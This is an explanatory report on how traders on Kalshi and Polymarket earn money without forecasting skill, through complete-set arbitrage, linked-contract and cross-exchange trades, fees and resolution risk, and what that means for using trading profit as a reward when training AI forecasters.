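# Prediction-market profits that require no forecasting skill, and what they mean for training AI forecasters on profit

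## How event contracts are traded, and what counts as forecasting skill

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events such as an election, an interest-rate decision or a football match. The basic contract, called an event contract, pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. A trader who expects the event buys a YES share, and one who doubts it buys a NO share, which pays $1 if the event does not happen.

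Economists liked prediction markets long before they were large, because a trader who knows something others don't can profit by trading on it, which moves the price toward the truth. In a 2007 statement, described in a 2026 essay in the magazine Asterisk, Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other scholars argued that these markets could improve public and private decisions. But some traders make money without knowing anything about the event that others don't. To see how, it helps to start with a trade in which such knowledge is profitable.

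Suppose a YES share costs 40 cents and the true chance of the event is 50%. The buyer is equally likely to gain 60 cents, when the share pays $1, or to lose the 40 cents, so the expected gain is 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 10 cents. In general, the expected gain on a YES share is the true probability minus the price in dollars. Whoever bought the matching NO share at 60 cents has an expected loss of 10 cents, because the two shares together cost $1 and pay $1.

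An expected gain of 10 cents on a 40-cent contract is a very large advantage, but it is still hard to detect from a single trade. The trade either gains 60 cents or loses 40, so the standard deviation is 50 cents, five times the expected gain. Over a hundred independent trades of this kind, the expected profit is $10 and the standard deviation is $5.

The same arithmetic explains why people read a price as a probability. Traders who think the event is more likely than the price implies will buy, and those who think it is less likely will sell, until neither side expects to gain from another trade. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, give the standard condition that this reading holds if traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care about their average gain and not about the risk they take to get it. In practice, the price is an approximation, because fees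 and the cost of tying up money for months distort it a little, and biases that many traders share can distort it a lot.

### Orders, fees and resolution

A contract rarely has a single price, because it trades through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Traders who post these offers are called makers, and traders who accept them are called takers. If the highest offer to buy YES is 38 cents and the lowest offer to sell it is 42 cents, the gap of 4 cents is the spread, and analysts usually take the midpoint, 40 cents, as the market's probability.

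With a true chance of 50%, a taker who buys at 42 expects to gain 8 cents, not 10. The same trader could post an offer to buy at 38 and wait, hoping to gain 12. But there may be no seller at 38, and the people most eager to sell at that price include anyone who has just learned that the event will not happen. Makers' losses to traders who know more, or know it sooner, are called adverse selection. A maker who is slow to withdraw an offer after news breaks is left with a stale quote, a posted price that no longer reflects public information. The trader picks the same side, YES, in both versions of the trade, so the difference between 8 cents and 12 comes entirely from execution, which is when, at what price and by which kind of order the trade happens.

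Shares are created when traders put up money for them, not issued by a company. On Polymarket, one of the two main exchanges, an offer to buy YES at 60 cents can match an offer to buy NO at 40 cents (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025, *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*). The system locks up the combined dollar and creates one share of each kind. A single user can also put in a dollar and receive both shares, or return a pair and get a dollar back. The pair is the simplest complete set, a group of shares of which exactly one must pay. In an election with five candidates, a YES share on each candidate forms a larger complete set, provided no one else can win.

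Kalshi, the other main exchange, also makes both sides pay up front. The YES buyer deposits the price and the NO buyer deposits the rest of the dollar, so the winner's payout doesn't depend on whether the loser can pay. The drawback is that the money sits idle until the contract pays out or the trader sells.

Exchanges also charge fees, which determine whether many strategies are profitable. A 1-cent fee would cut the taker's expected gain in the example from 8 cents to 7, but it would make a strategy that earns half a cent a share lose money. *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that Kalshi took $18.2 million in fees on $3.01 billion of volume on one record day in September 2026, or about 0.6 cents per dollar traded.

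The last step is resolution, the official decision on whether the event happened. Kalshi settles its own contracts and pays the winners from the deposits it holds. Polymarket, as Saguillo and colleagues described it in 2025, relies on an outside system called UMA. Someone proposes an outcome, and it stands unless another person challenges it within a set period. If it is challenged, holders of UMA's digital token vote. A trader can be right about the event and still lose money at this step. At the 2024 World Blitz chess championship, the organizers declared two winners, Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi, but only one outcome in Polymarket's contract could pay. Saguillo and colleagues also note that a few large token holders can sway a vote.

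### Kalshi and Polymarket

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator, approved Kalshi as a regulated US exchange in November 2020. Polymarket developed outside that system, on a blockchain, a public ledger of transactions. It paid the CFTC a $1.4 million penalty in 2022 for running an unregistered platform, then agreed in 2025 to buy a licensed exchange for $112 million. *Polymarket vs Kalshi* (Everything-PR, 2026) puts October 2026 volume at $98.15 billion for Kalshi and $14.77 billion for Polymarket's US exchange. Kalshi has grown very fast. Its volume for the whole third quarter was about $142 billion, according to *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026), and about $68 billion of that was parlays, bets that pay only if several things all happen. Investors valued the company at $40 billion in October,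 up from $22 billion in May, according to *Kalshi Raised $1 Billion at a $40 Billion Valuation* (HedgeCo.Net, 2026).

These volumes usually count each contract at its face value of $1, whatever the buyer paid for it, so most of the total is not money at risk. On Kalshi's record Saturday, long-shot parlays made up 38% of volume, or more than $1.1 billion, but buyers staked only $4.1 million on them, roughly a third of a cent for each dollar of possible winnings.

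Most of the trading is also on questions a policymaker wouldn't ask. Chernikova (2026), in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*, cites data in which sports and combination bets made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days before November 20, while finance and economics made up less than 1%. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, finds $2.7 billion of trading on that year's US elections across both exchanges. Kalshi alone had more trading than that on one Saturday in September, if the two sources count volume the same way.

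Professional traders now use prediction markets too. By Kalshi's own figures, which exclude market makers, institutions traded $26.3 billion on the exchange in October, up from $622.7 million in April.

Researchers can learn different things from the two exchanges' records. Polymarket's blockchain shows every trade by account, so anyone can add up what a given account won or lost, though one person may control several accounts. Kalshi does not reveal who traded, but it publishes the prices on offer and, for every trade, whether the taker bought YES or NO. Bartlett and O'Hara used Kalshi's records to compute makers' gains and losses on 41.6 million trades without knowing who the makers were.

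### Measuring a forecast

Forecasters can be graded on profit, but the standard alternative is the Brier score, which involves no trading. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives 70% to something that then happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09; if it doesn't happen, the score is 0.49. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Confident forecasts that turn out wrong score much worse. In December 2021 Kalshi had a contract on whether Germany's COVID cases would pass 35,000 in a given week. Asterisk reports that it stood at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it resolved YES. That price had a Brier score of 0.94, close to the worst possible score of 1.

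The error is squared so that forecasters do best, on average, by stating exactly what they believe. If the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term is the event's own unpredictability, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the penalty for stating a chance other than the true one, and it is zero only when p equals q.

The accuracy edge is the amount by which a forecaster's probabilities score better than the market's prices on the same questions. Suppose the market prices a hundred contracts like the one in the first example at 40%, a forecaster puts each at 50%, and fifty of the events happen. The market's average score is 0.26 and the forecaster's is 0.25, so the accuracy edge is 0.01. This is much smaller than the 10 cents a share because it is the square of the same 0.10 disagreement.

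A forecaster can be more accurate than the market price and still lose money. Suppose the true chance is 41% and a forecaster knows it, while the best bid is still 38 cents and the best ask 42. The forecaster's estimate is more accurate than the 40-cent midpoint, but buying at 42 loses a cent on average. A market maker who buys one share at 38 and sells another at 42 earns 4 cents before fees, even if the maker's own estimate is the same as the midpoint. Being more accurate than the price also means more in some markets than in others. When the Asterisk essayist compared contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, higher volume was associated with better accuracy only among contracts that lasted 90 days or more.

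### Profit without forecasting skill

A strategy needs no forecasting skill if it would still make money when the trader's probabilities are no better than what anyone could look up. To test this, we can replace the trader's private beliefs about the event with public information, such as the midpoint price, the current score of the match, or how often similar events have happened before, and check whether the strategy still profits. Someone who reads the same news as everybody else but reasons from it to a better probability does have skill, and would lose that advantage in the replacement.

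Arbitrage requires no forecasting skill. If YES costs 45 cents and NO costs 52, the pair costs 97 cents and pays $1 whatever happens, so the trader doesn't need to estimate a probability, though the second purchase may fail or the contract may settle unexpectedly. Saguillo and colleagues estimate that traders made about $40 million from arbitrage on Polymarket in the year to April 2025, including from trades that linked separate markets. Traders with fast connections can also profit without a better forecast. They act on news that is already public, such as a goal or a jump in the price of Bitcoin, and take a stale quote before its maker can withdraw it.

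A simple market maker earns the spread by trading with people on both sides who don't want to wait. Eric Zitzewitz, a Dartmouth economist who studies these markets, told Chernikova that some of the institutions now active on them trade this way and mostly try to keep their positions balanced. Platform rewards are even further removed from forecasting, because the money comes from the exchange rather than from another trader's mistake. Kalshi, for example, pays members for posting orders that improve the order book.

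Overpriced longshots are the borderline case. Contracts on unlikely outcomes tend to cost more than their true chances warrant, a pattern known as the longshot bias. Suppose contracts priced at 5 cents pay off only 3% of the time. A trader who buys NO on all of them at 95 cents makes 2 cents a share on average without studying any of the events. The 3% figure comes from public records, so by the test this is not skill. Yet the trader's probabilities are better than the market's and would score slightly higher on accuracy. Bartlett and O'Hara similarly say that Kalshi's makers need not forecast any single outcome better than the market, so long as other traders' overpayment is predictable in the aggregate. It seems fairest to call this knowledge about traders rather than about events, though finding the pattern still took some work.

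Two other sources of profit fall outside this group, but they aren't forecasting skill either. One is inside information. Before the February 2026 Super Bowl, Kalshi listed a contract on whether Jeff Bezos would attend. His stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, fraternity members bought NO, and the YES price fell from about 70 cents to 30. They would not have made this profit with only public information, and their access to the family's plans would not help them on the next question. Bartlett and O'Hara cite an estimate by Mitts and Ofir of about $143 million in anomalous profit from suspected trading of this sort on the two exchanges.

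The other is influence over the event. Kalshi has sanctioned a political candidate who bet on his own race. A candidate knows things about the campaign that voters don't, but he can also change the result, and a trader who can do that doesn't need to predict it.

This matters for AI training because developers of AI forecasters want a reward that comes from the world rather than from a human grader's opinion, and event contracts supply many of them. Each contract resolves on a known question, usually at a known date, and has a market price to compare with the forecast. The Asterisk essayist's company, FutureSearch, put AI forecasters into a play-money market in January 2024 and reports that they outperformed most human traders. Trading profit is an obvious candidate for the reward, since it is a single number and is supposed to reward being right when others are wrong. But a model trained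 on profit gets the same reward for 3 cents earned on a complete set as for 3 cents earned by forecasting an event more accurately than the market price.

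## Arbitrage within Polymarket: buying sets of contracts that must pay a dollar

Suppose three candidates are running for an office, and YES shares on them cost 45, 30 and 22 cents on Polymarket. One of the three must win, so a trader who buys one share of each pays 97 cents for a complete set and receives $1 when the market resolves. The profit is 3 cents, about 3.1% of the money put in, and the trader doesn't need an opinion on who will win.

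The trader does need to know that the list is complete. If someone else wins, all three shares are worthless and the trader loses 97 cents. Even a 3% chance of that reduces the expected profit to zero, and a trader who has to judge whether the chance is 1% or 5% is forecasting again.

Prices can also be too high. Suppose the best bids for YES on the three candidates are 50, 32 and 22 cents, which add up to $1.04. Polymarket can pair a YES buyer with a NO buyer, so a bid of 50 cents for YES also lets someone buy NO at 50. NO shares on the three candidates then cost 50, 68 and 78 cents, for a total of $1.96. If one of the three wins, the other two NO shares pay and the trader receives $2. With n candidates, a full set of NO shares pays n − 1 dollars, and the profit is the sum of the YES bids minus a dollar. The trade also makes money if an unlisted candidate wins, because all three NO shares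 pay and the trader receives $3.

Sethi (2016), in *Fee Structure Distortions in Prediction Markets*, found these same totals on PredictIt, an older exchange for political contracts. Betting against all three listed outcomes of the 2016 presidential election, by party, cost $1.96 and was sure to return $2. The opportunity lasted because fees wiped out the profit. If an exchange takes 10% of the gain on each winning share and gives no credit for the loss on the losing one, the fee on the set in the example is between 5.4 and 8.2 cents, depending on who wins, which is more than the 4-cent profit. Stershic and Gujral, in *Arbitrage in Political Prediction Markets*, found that PredictIt's contracts were chronically mispriced compared with those on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a university-run exchange. The main differences they discuss are PredictIt's fee on profits and its limits on contracts.

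The third kind of trade uses two separate questions. Suppose "candidate X wins" trades at 55 cents and "X's party wins" trades at 52 cents. X is the party's nominee and can't win without the party winning, so the candidate's contract should never cost more than the party's. A trader can buy YES on the party at 52 cents and NO on the candidate at 45 cents, for a total of 97 cents.

| Result | Party YES pays | Candidate NO pays | Total |
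|---|---|---|---|
| X wins | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| X's party wins with a different candidate | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| Another party wins | $0 | $1 | $1 |

The pair pays at least a dollar in every case. If X drops out and a replacement wins for the party, it pays two.

### Prices that no set of probabilities can explain

In all three examples, no assignment of probabilities to the possible results would produce the prices. This is easiest to see with the candidate and party contracts, because two prices can be plotted on a graph, with the candidate's on the horizontal axis and the party's on the vertical. The possible payoffs are only three points on this graph: (1, 1) if both contracts pay, (0, 1) if only the party's pays, and (0, 0) if neither does.

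Now suppose X has a 40% chance of winning, and there is a 5% chance that the party wins with someone else. The fair prices are then 40 cents and 45 cents. That point is an average of the three payoff points, weighted by their probabilities, so it lies inside the triangle they form, as it would for any other probabilities. This triangle is the convex hull of the payoffs, the smallest region with no dents that contains them all. Prices of 55 and 52 cents fall just outside it, below the diagonal side.

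If a point lies outside a convex hull, a straight line can always separate the two, and that line corresponds to a trade. Here the trade is to buy the party's contract and sell the candidate's. The combination is worth $0, $1 or $0 at the three corners, so its final value can't be negative, yet at current prices a trader receives 3 cents to take it. (Buying NO on the candidate has the same effect as selling YES, except that the trader puts up the money first.) With a thousand contracts, the graph has a thousand dimensions and the line becomes a flat surface, but the argument is the same. *Combinatorial Arbitrage in Prediction Markets* (Zhai et al., 2026) proves the general result that prices outside the convex hull of the possible payoffs admit arbitrage.

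The trade is hard to find because thirty yes-or-no contracts have more than a billion combinations of results. Logic rules out most of them, but a trader would have to know which. Zhai and colleagues use integer programming, a family of methods for finding the best solution to a problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Each contract becomes a variable that equals 1 if it pays and 0 if it doesn't, and each logical link becomes a constraint. "The candidate can't win unless the party does" becomes "candidate ≤ party", and "exactly one of these three wins" becomes "a + b + c = 1". A solver can then find the result in which a given portfolio pays least, usually without going through every combination. If that payout exceeds the portfolio's cost, the portfolio is an arbitrage, and the best one has the largest guaranteed gain.

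The method is older than Polymarket. *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (2016) describes an exchange in which a central algorithm sells every share and periodically uses an integer-programming solver to make its prices consistent. Such an exchange would leave much less profit for arbitrageurs. Polymarket has no such algorithm. Each question has its own order book, and traders make the prices of related questions consistent when they find it profitable.

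### How much traders have earned

Saguillo and colleagues based their estimate of about $40 million on blockchain records for the 17,218 yes-or-no contracts in markets that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025. For each account, they looked for shares that formed a set, treated trades within about an hour of each other as one operation, and counted the gap between the set's cost and its guaranteed payout as profit. They deducted no trading fees because Polymarket charged none at the time.

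| Trade | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| NO on every outcome of a market, bought too cheaply | $17.3 million |
| YES on every outcome, bought too cheaply | $11.1 million |
| YES on every outcome, sold too dearly | $0.6 million |
| YES and NO on one contract, bought for less than $1 | $5.9 million |
| YES and NO on one contract, sold for more than $1 | $4.7 million |
| Linked markets | $0.1 million |

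The most profitable account made $2.0 million in 4,049 transactions, or about $500 per transaction. The top ten accounts made $8.2 million, roughly a fifth of the total. Most of them traded thousands of times, as one would expect of automated programs, but two made $769,000 and $425,000 in about 200 transactions each.

The $10.6 million from YES and NO shares on the same contract is doubtful. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) leaves this kind of trade out of its own estimate, because Polymarket's YES and NO prices come from a single order book. An offer to sell NO at 52 cents is also a bid for YES at 48. If someone is offering YES at 45, the exchange matches the two orders, and nobody gets the chance to buy the pair for 97 cents. Gebele and colleagues checked this over seven days in May 2026 by rebuilding the YES and NO books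 from 308 million of Polymarket's market-data messages. The books were exact mirror images apart from 20 isolated mismatches, which look like faults in the data feed.

Most of the $10.6 million probably came from accounts that bought the two shares at different times. Suppose an account buys YES at 45 cents, the price rises to 60 within the hour, and the account then buys NO at 40. The pair has cost 85 cents and will pay $1, so the 15-cent profit is now certain, but it was not certain when the account bought the first share. If the price of YES had fallen to 30 cents instead, NO would have cost 70 cents and the pair $1.15, for a loss of 15 cents. A total that includes only pairs bought for less than a dollar leaves out such losses.

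One account in the data bought YES and NO on the same contract for less than 2 cents each and made $58,983. In a mirrored order book, both shares can't be on sale at that price at the same moment. The account may have been quick, lucky or making a market, but it's hard to see how the trade could have been riskless from the start. Some traders in short-term Bitcoin contracts deliberately buy the two sides one after the other.

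For markets with several outcomes, Gebele and colleagues had a better way to identify arbitrage, based on Polymarket's NegRisk Adapter, a tool that lets traders cash in sets of NO shares early. In the example with bids of 104 cents, a trader who holds NO on all three candidates can exchange them for the $2 without waiting for the election.

The tool also accepts part of a set. With candidates A, B and C, NO shares on A and B together pay $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins, the same as a dollar plus a YES share on C. So the trader can buy the two NO shares for 50 + 68 = 118 cents, exchange them for a dollar and a YES share on C, and sell that share to the 22-cent bidder. This brings in 122 cents, so the profit is still 4 cents, on a smaller outlay. There is no equivalent tool for YES shares, so whoever buys the 97-cent set from the first example has to hold it until the market resolves or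 find buyers for the separate shares.

Each use of the tool leaves a record on the blockchain. Gebele and colleagues counted a profit if an account used the tool on NO shares it had acquired within about the previous ten seconds, or assembled a complete set within ten minutes. Their total for the same year that Saguillo and colleagues studied was $291,424.

Leaving out same-contract trades explains only about a quarter of the drop from $40 million. The rest, from $29 million to $0.3 million, comes from the stricter definition. Saguillo and colleagues allowed an hour between purchases and let an account skip unlikely outcomes, filling in an estimated price for the missing shares. But an account that buys the two leading candidates in the morning and ignores the others hasn't locked in a profit. The stricter definition is imperfect too, since it excludes a set that takes eleven minutes to assemble.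 Still, the hundredfold gap suggests that most of the $40 million came from trades that carried real risk, at least for a while. Gebele and colleagues reasonably attribute the difference to the two estimates measuring different things, but only theirs comes close to measuring arbitrage in the strict sense.

Over their whole sample, which covers events listed through 2025, they find $1.12 million in profit. About 97% of it came through the NegRisk Adapter, and a small group of accounts made most of that. The total is partly an estimate, because they had to assign a value to YES shares that accounts received and didn't sell. It also excludes an episode on December 12, 2025, in which three accounts made about $382,000 in seven minutes, possibly by coordinating with whoever was on the other side. Sets that accounts held to the end earned very little by comparison. On the current order-book system,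 Gebele and colleagues found 5,923 profitable ones, with an average profit of less than $5.

Conversions have also become less profitable. The median profit on a conversion was about $1 until July 2024, around 20 cents in late 2024 and 2025, and 8 cents by early 2026. By then, more accounts were taking part and losses were more common.

### How quickly mispricings close, and how much one can trade

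Sets of NO shares, which traders can cash in early, are now rarely mispriced. Gebele and colleagues replayed Polymarket's order books for sampled hours in April and May 2026 and looked for sets that would have made a profit after fees. They found 2,098 episodes of such mispricing on the YES side and only 36 on the NO side. The YES-side episodes that both began and ended while they were watching lasted a median of 16 seconds. But 366 of the 624 episodes in their analysis of duration lasted at least 50 minutes. Traders probably noticed these but found the profit too small to justify tying up their money until the market resolved.

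Contracts on live sports resolve within hours, so the wait is much shorter. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, recorded the best prices on basketball contracts every few seconds during 173 games in February and March 2026, collecting 75 million snapshots. They found only seven cases during play in which the two sides of a contract together cost less than a dollar. The median duration was 3.6 seconds, about the shortest their equipment could register. A trader who put up to $100 into each would have made $210 in a month, nearly all of it from one lopsided game. Gebele and colleagues suspect that even these few cases could be errors in the data feed.

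Linked contracts offered more arbitrage. A team that wins by at least two points has also won the game, so a contract on the two-point win should never cost more than a contract on the win. When it did, a trader could buy "team A wins" and "team B loses by one point or wins", at least one of which must pay a dollar, for less than a dollar. Cheng and colleagues counted 290 such episodes, almost all of them during play and most of them late in the game, when a single basket moves the odds a lot. The typical episode during play lasted 16 seconds, and the median return was about 1%.

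But in 77% of the episodes, thin order books limited the trade to an average of 14.8 shares, which at a 1% return is a profit of about 15 cents. The pair would have paid $2 if team A had won by exactly one point, but this never happened in the episodes. These figures may understate the available profit, though not by enough to make a living from it. Cheng and colleagues looked only at the best price on each side, so someone willing to pay slightly more could sometimes have bought more shares. The researchers would also have missed any gap that opened and closed between two snapshots.

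Zhai and colleagues report much higher profits from a simulation covering a wider range of contracts. They identified 1.9 million logical relations among more than 255,000 contracts, then replayed Polymarket's full order books with an imaginary arbitrageur who bought every mispriced portfolio. The arbitrageur earned 3.5% a week after spreads and fees, which would grow money about sixfold in a year if reinvested at the same rate.

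Real traders should expect to earn less than this, because the simulated arbitrageur takes every share on offer at every opportunity, as if it had no competitors, and reinvests its money as soon as a portfolio resolves. The figure also leaves out money still tied up in portfolios that hadn't settled. If most of the opportunities are as small as those in basketball, a trader could earn 3.5% a week on a modest sum but have nowhere to invest a larger one. The simulation is best read as an upper limit on what a very fast and careful trader could make, and as evidence that prices on related Polymarket contracts are still often inconsistent.

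### What can go wrong

An arbitrageur on Polymarket has to buy each share in a set with a separate order, and some orders may fill while others don't. Suppose the trader in the first example has bought shares on two candidates for 75 cents when the price of the third jumps from 22 to 28 cents. Completing the set now costs $1.03 and locks in a loss of 3 cents. The trader can instead keep the two shares, but they amount to an ordinary, unintended bet against the third candidate. News may also have caused the jump, in which case the two shares are already worth less than 75 cents. Because of this risk, when Saguillo and colleagues searched price histories for opportunities, they ignored any worth less than 5 cents on the dollar.

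The smallest order in the set limits how many sets the trader can buy. If 1,000 shares are available on each of two candidates and 15 on the third, the trader can buy only 15 sets.

The value of a trade also depends on how long the money is tied up. A 3-cent gain on 97 cents is excellent if the market resolves next week. If it resolves in a year, the return is 3.1%, and a trader who can earn 4% on cash would make more by holding cash. The ability to cash in NO shares early therefore makes a big difference. Gebele and colleagues built a prototype of the missing tool for YES shares and found that it would add little to the cost of a conversion. However, the exchange would first have to finalize the list of outcomes, because some Polymarket markets include placeholders for candidates who haven't been named yet.

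An arbitrage can also fail because the trader misreads the contracts' rules, and even ordinary words can be ambiguous. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, traders exchanged about $57 million in contracts on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform". According to Steptoe's *It's Not on the House*, she appeared briefly in the background of the halftime show, without a microphone, and the exchanges had to decide whether that counted. A program that treated "appears on stage" and "performs" as the same event could have bought a pair of shares that looked certain to pay a dollar and received nothing. The disputed chess championship of 2024, with its two winners, is an example of the same problem within a single market. The risk exists on a single exchange, but it is greatest when the same question trades on two exchanges with different rules.

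An arbitrageur also has little profit with which to cover a mistake of this kind. If each set costs 97 cents and earns a profit of 3 cents, one set that pays nothing cancels the profit on about 32 that pay as expected.

### Using language models to find linked contracts

Polymarket groups the candidates in an election into one market, so anyone can add up their prices. It doesn't tell traders when a contract in one market implies something about a contract in another. Someone has to find these links by reading the rules of both markets, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of markets. For example, 305 markets about the 2024 US election make 46,360 pairs.

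Saguillo and colleagues used a language model for this, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They showed it the questions from two markets and asked for every combination of true and false answers that could occur. Two unrelated markets with three outcomes each have nine possible combinations, so if the model listed fewer, the markets might be linked. They first tested it on 128 single markets, where the right answer was known because exactly one outcome could be true, and it got 101 right. It did worse with long lists of outcomes, so they kept each market's four most traded outcomes and combined the rest into a fifth.

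The model marked 1,576 of the 46,360 pairs as linked. A program then checked which of these had the exact structure needed for an arbitrage and kept 374. The researchers read those 374 and found that only 13 were right. The model had confused the popular vote with the electoral college, and the Senate with the House. Sometimes it looped until it had listed every combination, including impossible ones.

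The model also mistakenly treated the winner of a swing state and the winner of the presidency as logically linked. A candidate who wins Pennsylvania is more likely to win the election, but can still lose it, and a candidate who loses Pennsylvania can still win. To trade on that relationship, one has to forecast how often it fails. For "candidate X" and "X's party", one only has to know that X can't win without the party winning. The trade doesn't use the trader's estimate of X's chances, so replacing that estimate with the market price or a random number wouldn't affect the trade.

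The 13 pairs produced about $95,000 in profit, only 0.2% of the total estimate. Of that, $60,000 came from pairing a market on the Republican margin in the presidential race with one on which party would control the presidency, the House and the Senate. Linked markets may matter more than this small share implies, because Saguillo and colleagues compared only markets on the same topic with the same closing date, and they required that one group of outcomes be true exactly when another was. The candidate X example doesn't qualify, because the party can win without X. Zhai and colleagues searched far more widely, using both Polymarket's own data on its markets and an analysis of what the resolution rules mean. They found 1.9 million relations, so the earlier search probably missed a great deal.

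They also found that mispricings last longer and fewer traders take part when the links are harder to discover and the trades cost more to carry out. So a model that reads rules more carefully than its competitors could make money from these contracts even if its probabilities were no better than theirs. The model in the election study was a small one from early 2025, and much stronger models are now available.

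### Consistent prices and accurate prices

Arbitrage does improve prices a little. When traders buy the party's contract at 52 cents and sell candidate X's at 55, they push the two prices together, perhaps to 53.5 cents each. This lowers the sum of the two Brier scores whatever happens. If the party wins with a different candidate, the sum falls from 0.533 to 0.502. But in the two more likely cases, where X wins or the party loses, it falls by less than 0.0005.

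The improvement is small because arbitrage removes only the disagreement between the prices. If X's true chance is 30% and the party's is 35%, the contracts are still 23.5 and 18.5 cents too expensive, and no riskless trade can correct them. Similarly, traders who buy the 97-cent set might push the three candidates to 46, 31 and 23 cents. These prices add up to a dollar, so they leave no arbitrage even if the true chances are 20%, 30% and 50%. To fix that error, someone has to know that the third candidate is stronger than people think and risk money on it. Such errors can last even when they are common knowledge. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analyzes 588 million Polymarket trades and finds that purchases at less than 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, though the size of the bias depends heavily on how one groups the contracts.

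## The same question at two prices: arbitrage between Kalshi and Polymarket

Suppose Kalshi and Polymarket both list a contract on whether a party will win the Senate. YES costs 46 cents on Kalshi, and NO costs 50 cents on Polymarket. A trader who buys both pays 96 cents and should receive a dollar whoever wins, as with a complete set on one exchange. But the trader needs an account and money at each exchange, and pays a fee to both.

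Kalshi's general fee for takers, according to *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), is 0.07 × p × (1 − p) dollars per contract, where p is the price, with the total rounded up. Polymarket uses the same formula on its main exchange, but the rate depends on the subject. It is 0.05 for elections and sports, 0.01 for most other politics and zero for geopolitics. For 1,000 pairs, the costs are:

| | YES on Kalshi | NO on Polymarket | Total |
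|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | $460.00 | $500.00 | $960.00 |
| Fee | $17.39 | $12.50 | $29.89 |
| Money tied up | $477.39 | $512.50 | $989.89 |

The pairs pay $1,000, so the profit is $10.11, or 1.02%. Fees have taken three quarters of the original $40.

If the contracts settle in a week, 1.02% is equivalent to 53% a year, provided the trader can find an equally good pair every week. If they settle in six months, it is only 2% a year, and the same money in a savings account at 4% would have earned almost $20. Kalshi narrows the difference by paying interest on customers' balances, including money in open positions, according to *A quick survey of prediction market fees*. At 4%, the Kalshi half would earn about $9 in six months, bringing the total close to what the savings account would have paid.

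Selling early doesn't help much. Suppose the price of YES reaches 48 cents on both exchanges. The trader can then sell YES at 48 on Kalshi and NO at 52 on Polymarket, which brings in $1,000. But selling to posted bids costs another $30 in fees, which turns the $10 profit into a $20 loss.

Fees are lower in some cases. At Polymarket's lower rate for other politics markets, the profit would double to about $20. Fees are also small at extreme prices, so a pair bought at 6 and 90 cents would cost less than a cent in fees, leaving most of the 4-cent gap as profit. Polymarket doesn't charge makers, so the trader could also post an offer to buy NO and wait for someone to accept it, at the risk of ending up with only the YES shares. On Kalshi, some markets charge makers, and some have their own fee rates, according to Kalshi's *Fees* page.

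### How large the gaps are

The law of one price is the principle that identical goods should sell for the same price. In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) tested it on 102,275 non-sports events from ten exchanges. They first had to work out which contracts were identical, because exchanges write their own descriptions and share no system of identifiers.

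Their software kept only pairs of markets on different exchanges that covered the same broad subject and were open at overlapping times. It then converted each market's description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and found the 20 markets with the most similar numbers for each one. Finally, it used a language model to classify, from the descriptions and resolution rules, whether both contracts would pay in the same circumstances or whether one implied the other. A human checker labeled 1,000 of these harder cases and agreed with nearly all of the model's labels. About 6% of events had a match or a logical link on another exchange. These events typically stayed open for several weeks, while the median event in the data lasted about a day.

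Among the most heavily traded combinations, prices were typically 2–4% away from the break-even point for arbitrage, after estimated fees and spreads. Some pairs of identical contracts offered a profit for nearly the whole time both were open, and usually the same exchange had the higher price throughout. Other pairs almost never offered a profit, because one exchange's fees exceeded the price gap.

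These gaps would be less profitable now. Polymarket charged no fees during the period, which ended in August 2025. It now charges 1.25 cents on an election contract priced near 50 cents, which would come out of a gap of 2 to 4 cents.

Gebele and Matthes also simulated a trader who repeatedly bought the highest-yielding identical pair available and held it until it settled. The trader gained 1,219% in 800 days from 15 trades. If all the money was reinvested, that is about 19% per trade, several times the typical gap. Always choosing the largest gap tends to select thin markets and pairs whose rules differ in some way the software missed. The simulation also used typical spreads instead of the number of shares on offer, so it is weak evidence of how much money anyone could have made.

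The 2024 presidential election is better evidence, because both markets were very large. Traders exchanged $3.3 billion in Polymarket's contract and more than $1 billion in Kalshi's, and neither exchange charged a fee. Gebele and Matthes ignored any gap that lasted less than half an hour and still found that the prices differed by an average of about 3 cents before the networks called the race, and by as much as 7 cents for sustained periods. In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang studied more than 2,500 political markets on four exchanges during the last five weeks of the campaign and also found that identical contracts had different prices.

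VoxOdds, a price-comparison site, reports a much higher figure. In a snapshot of 36 matched contracts on October 5, 2026, a $100 order was a median 8.89% cheaper on the better of the two exchanges, fees included. This figure compares the cost of buying the same side on each exchange, so it doesn't measure arbitrage profit. Suppose YES costs 50 cents on one exchange and 54 on the other, where the best bid is 49. A buyer saves 4 cents by choosing the first exchange. An arbitrageur who buys YES there must also buy NO on the second exchange for 51 cents, paying a total of $1.01 for a guaranteed payout of $1.

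### Why the gaps last

News does pass between exchanges. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) compared nine betting platforms during the 2024 campaign and estimated that Polymarket and Betfair, a British betting exchange, together accounted for nearly 85% of price discovery, the process by which new information enters prices. Ng, Peng, Tao and Zhou, in a working paper that Gebele and Matthes cite, found that which exchange's prices move first depends on where trading is more liquid and where large traders are buying or selling. Fast traders can close the gaps left by slower exchanges in seconds or minutes, so these delays don't explain gaps that last for weeks.

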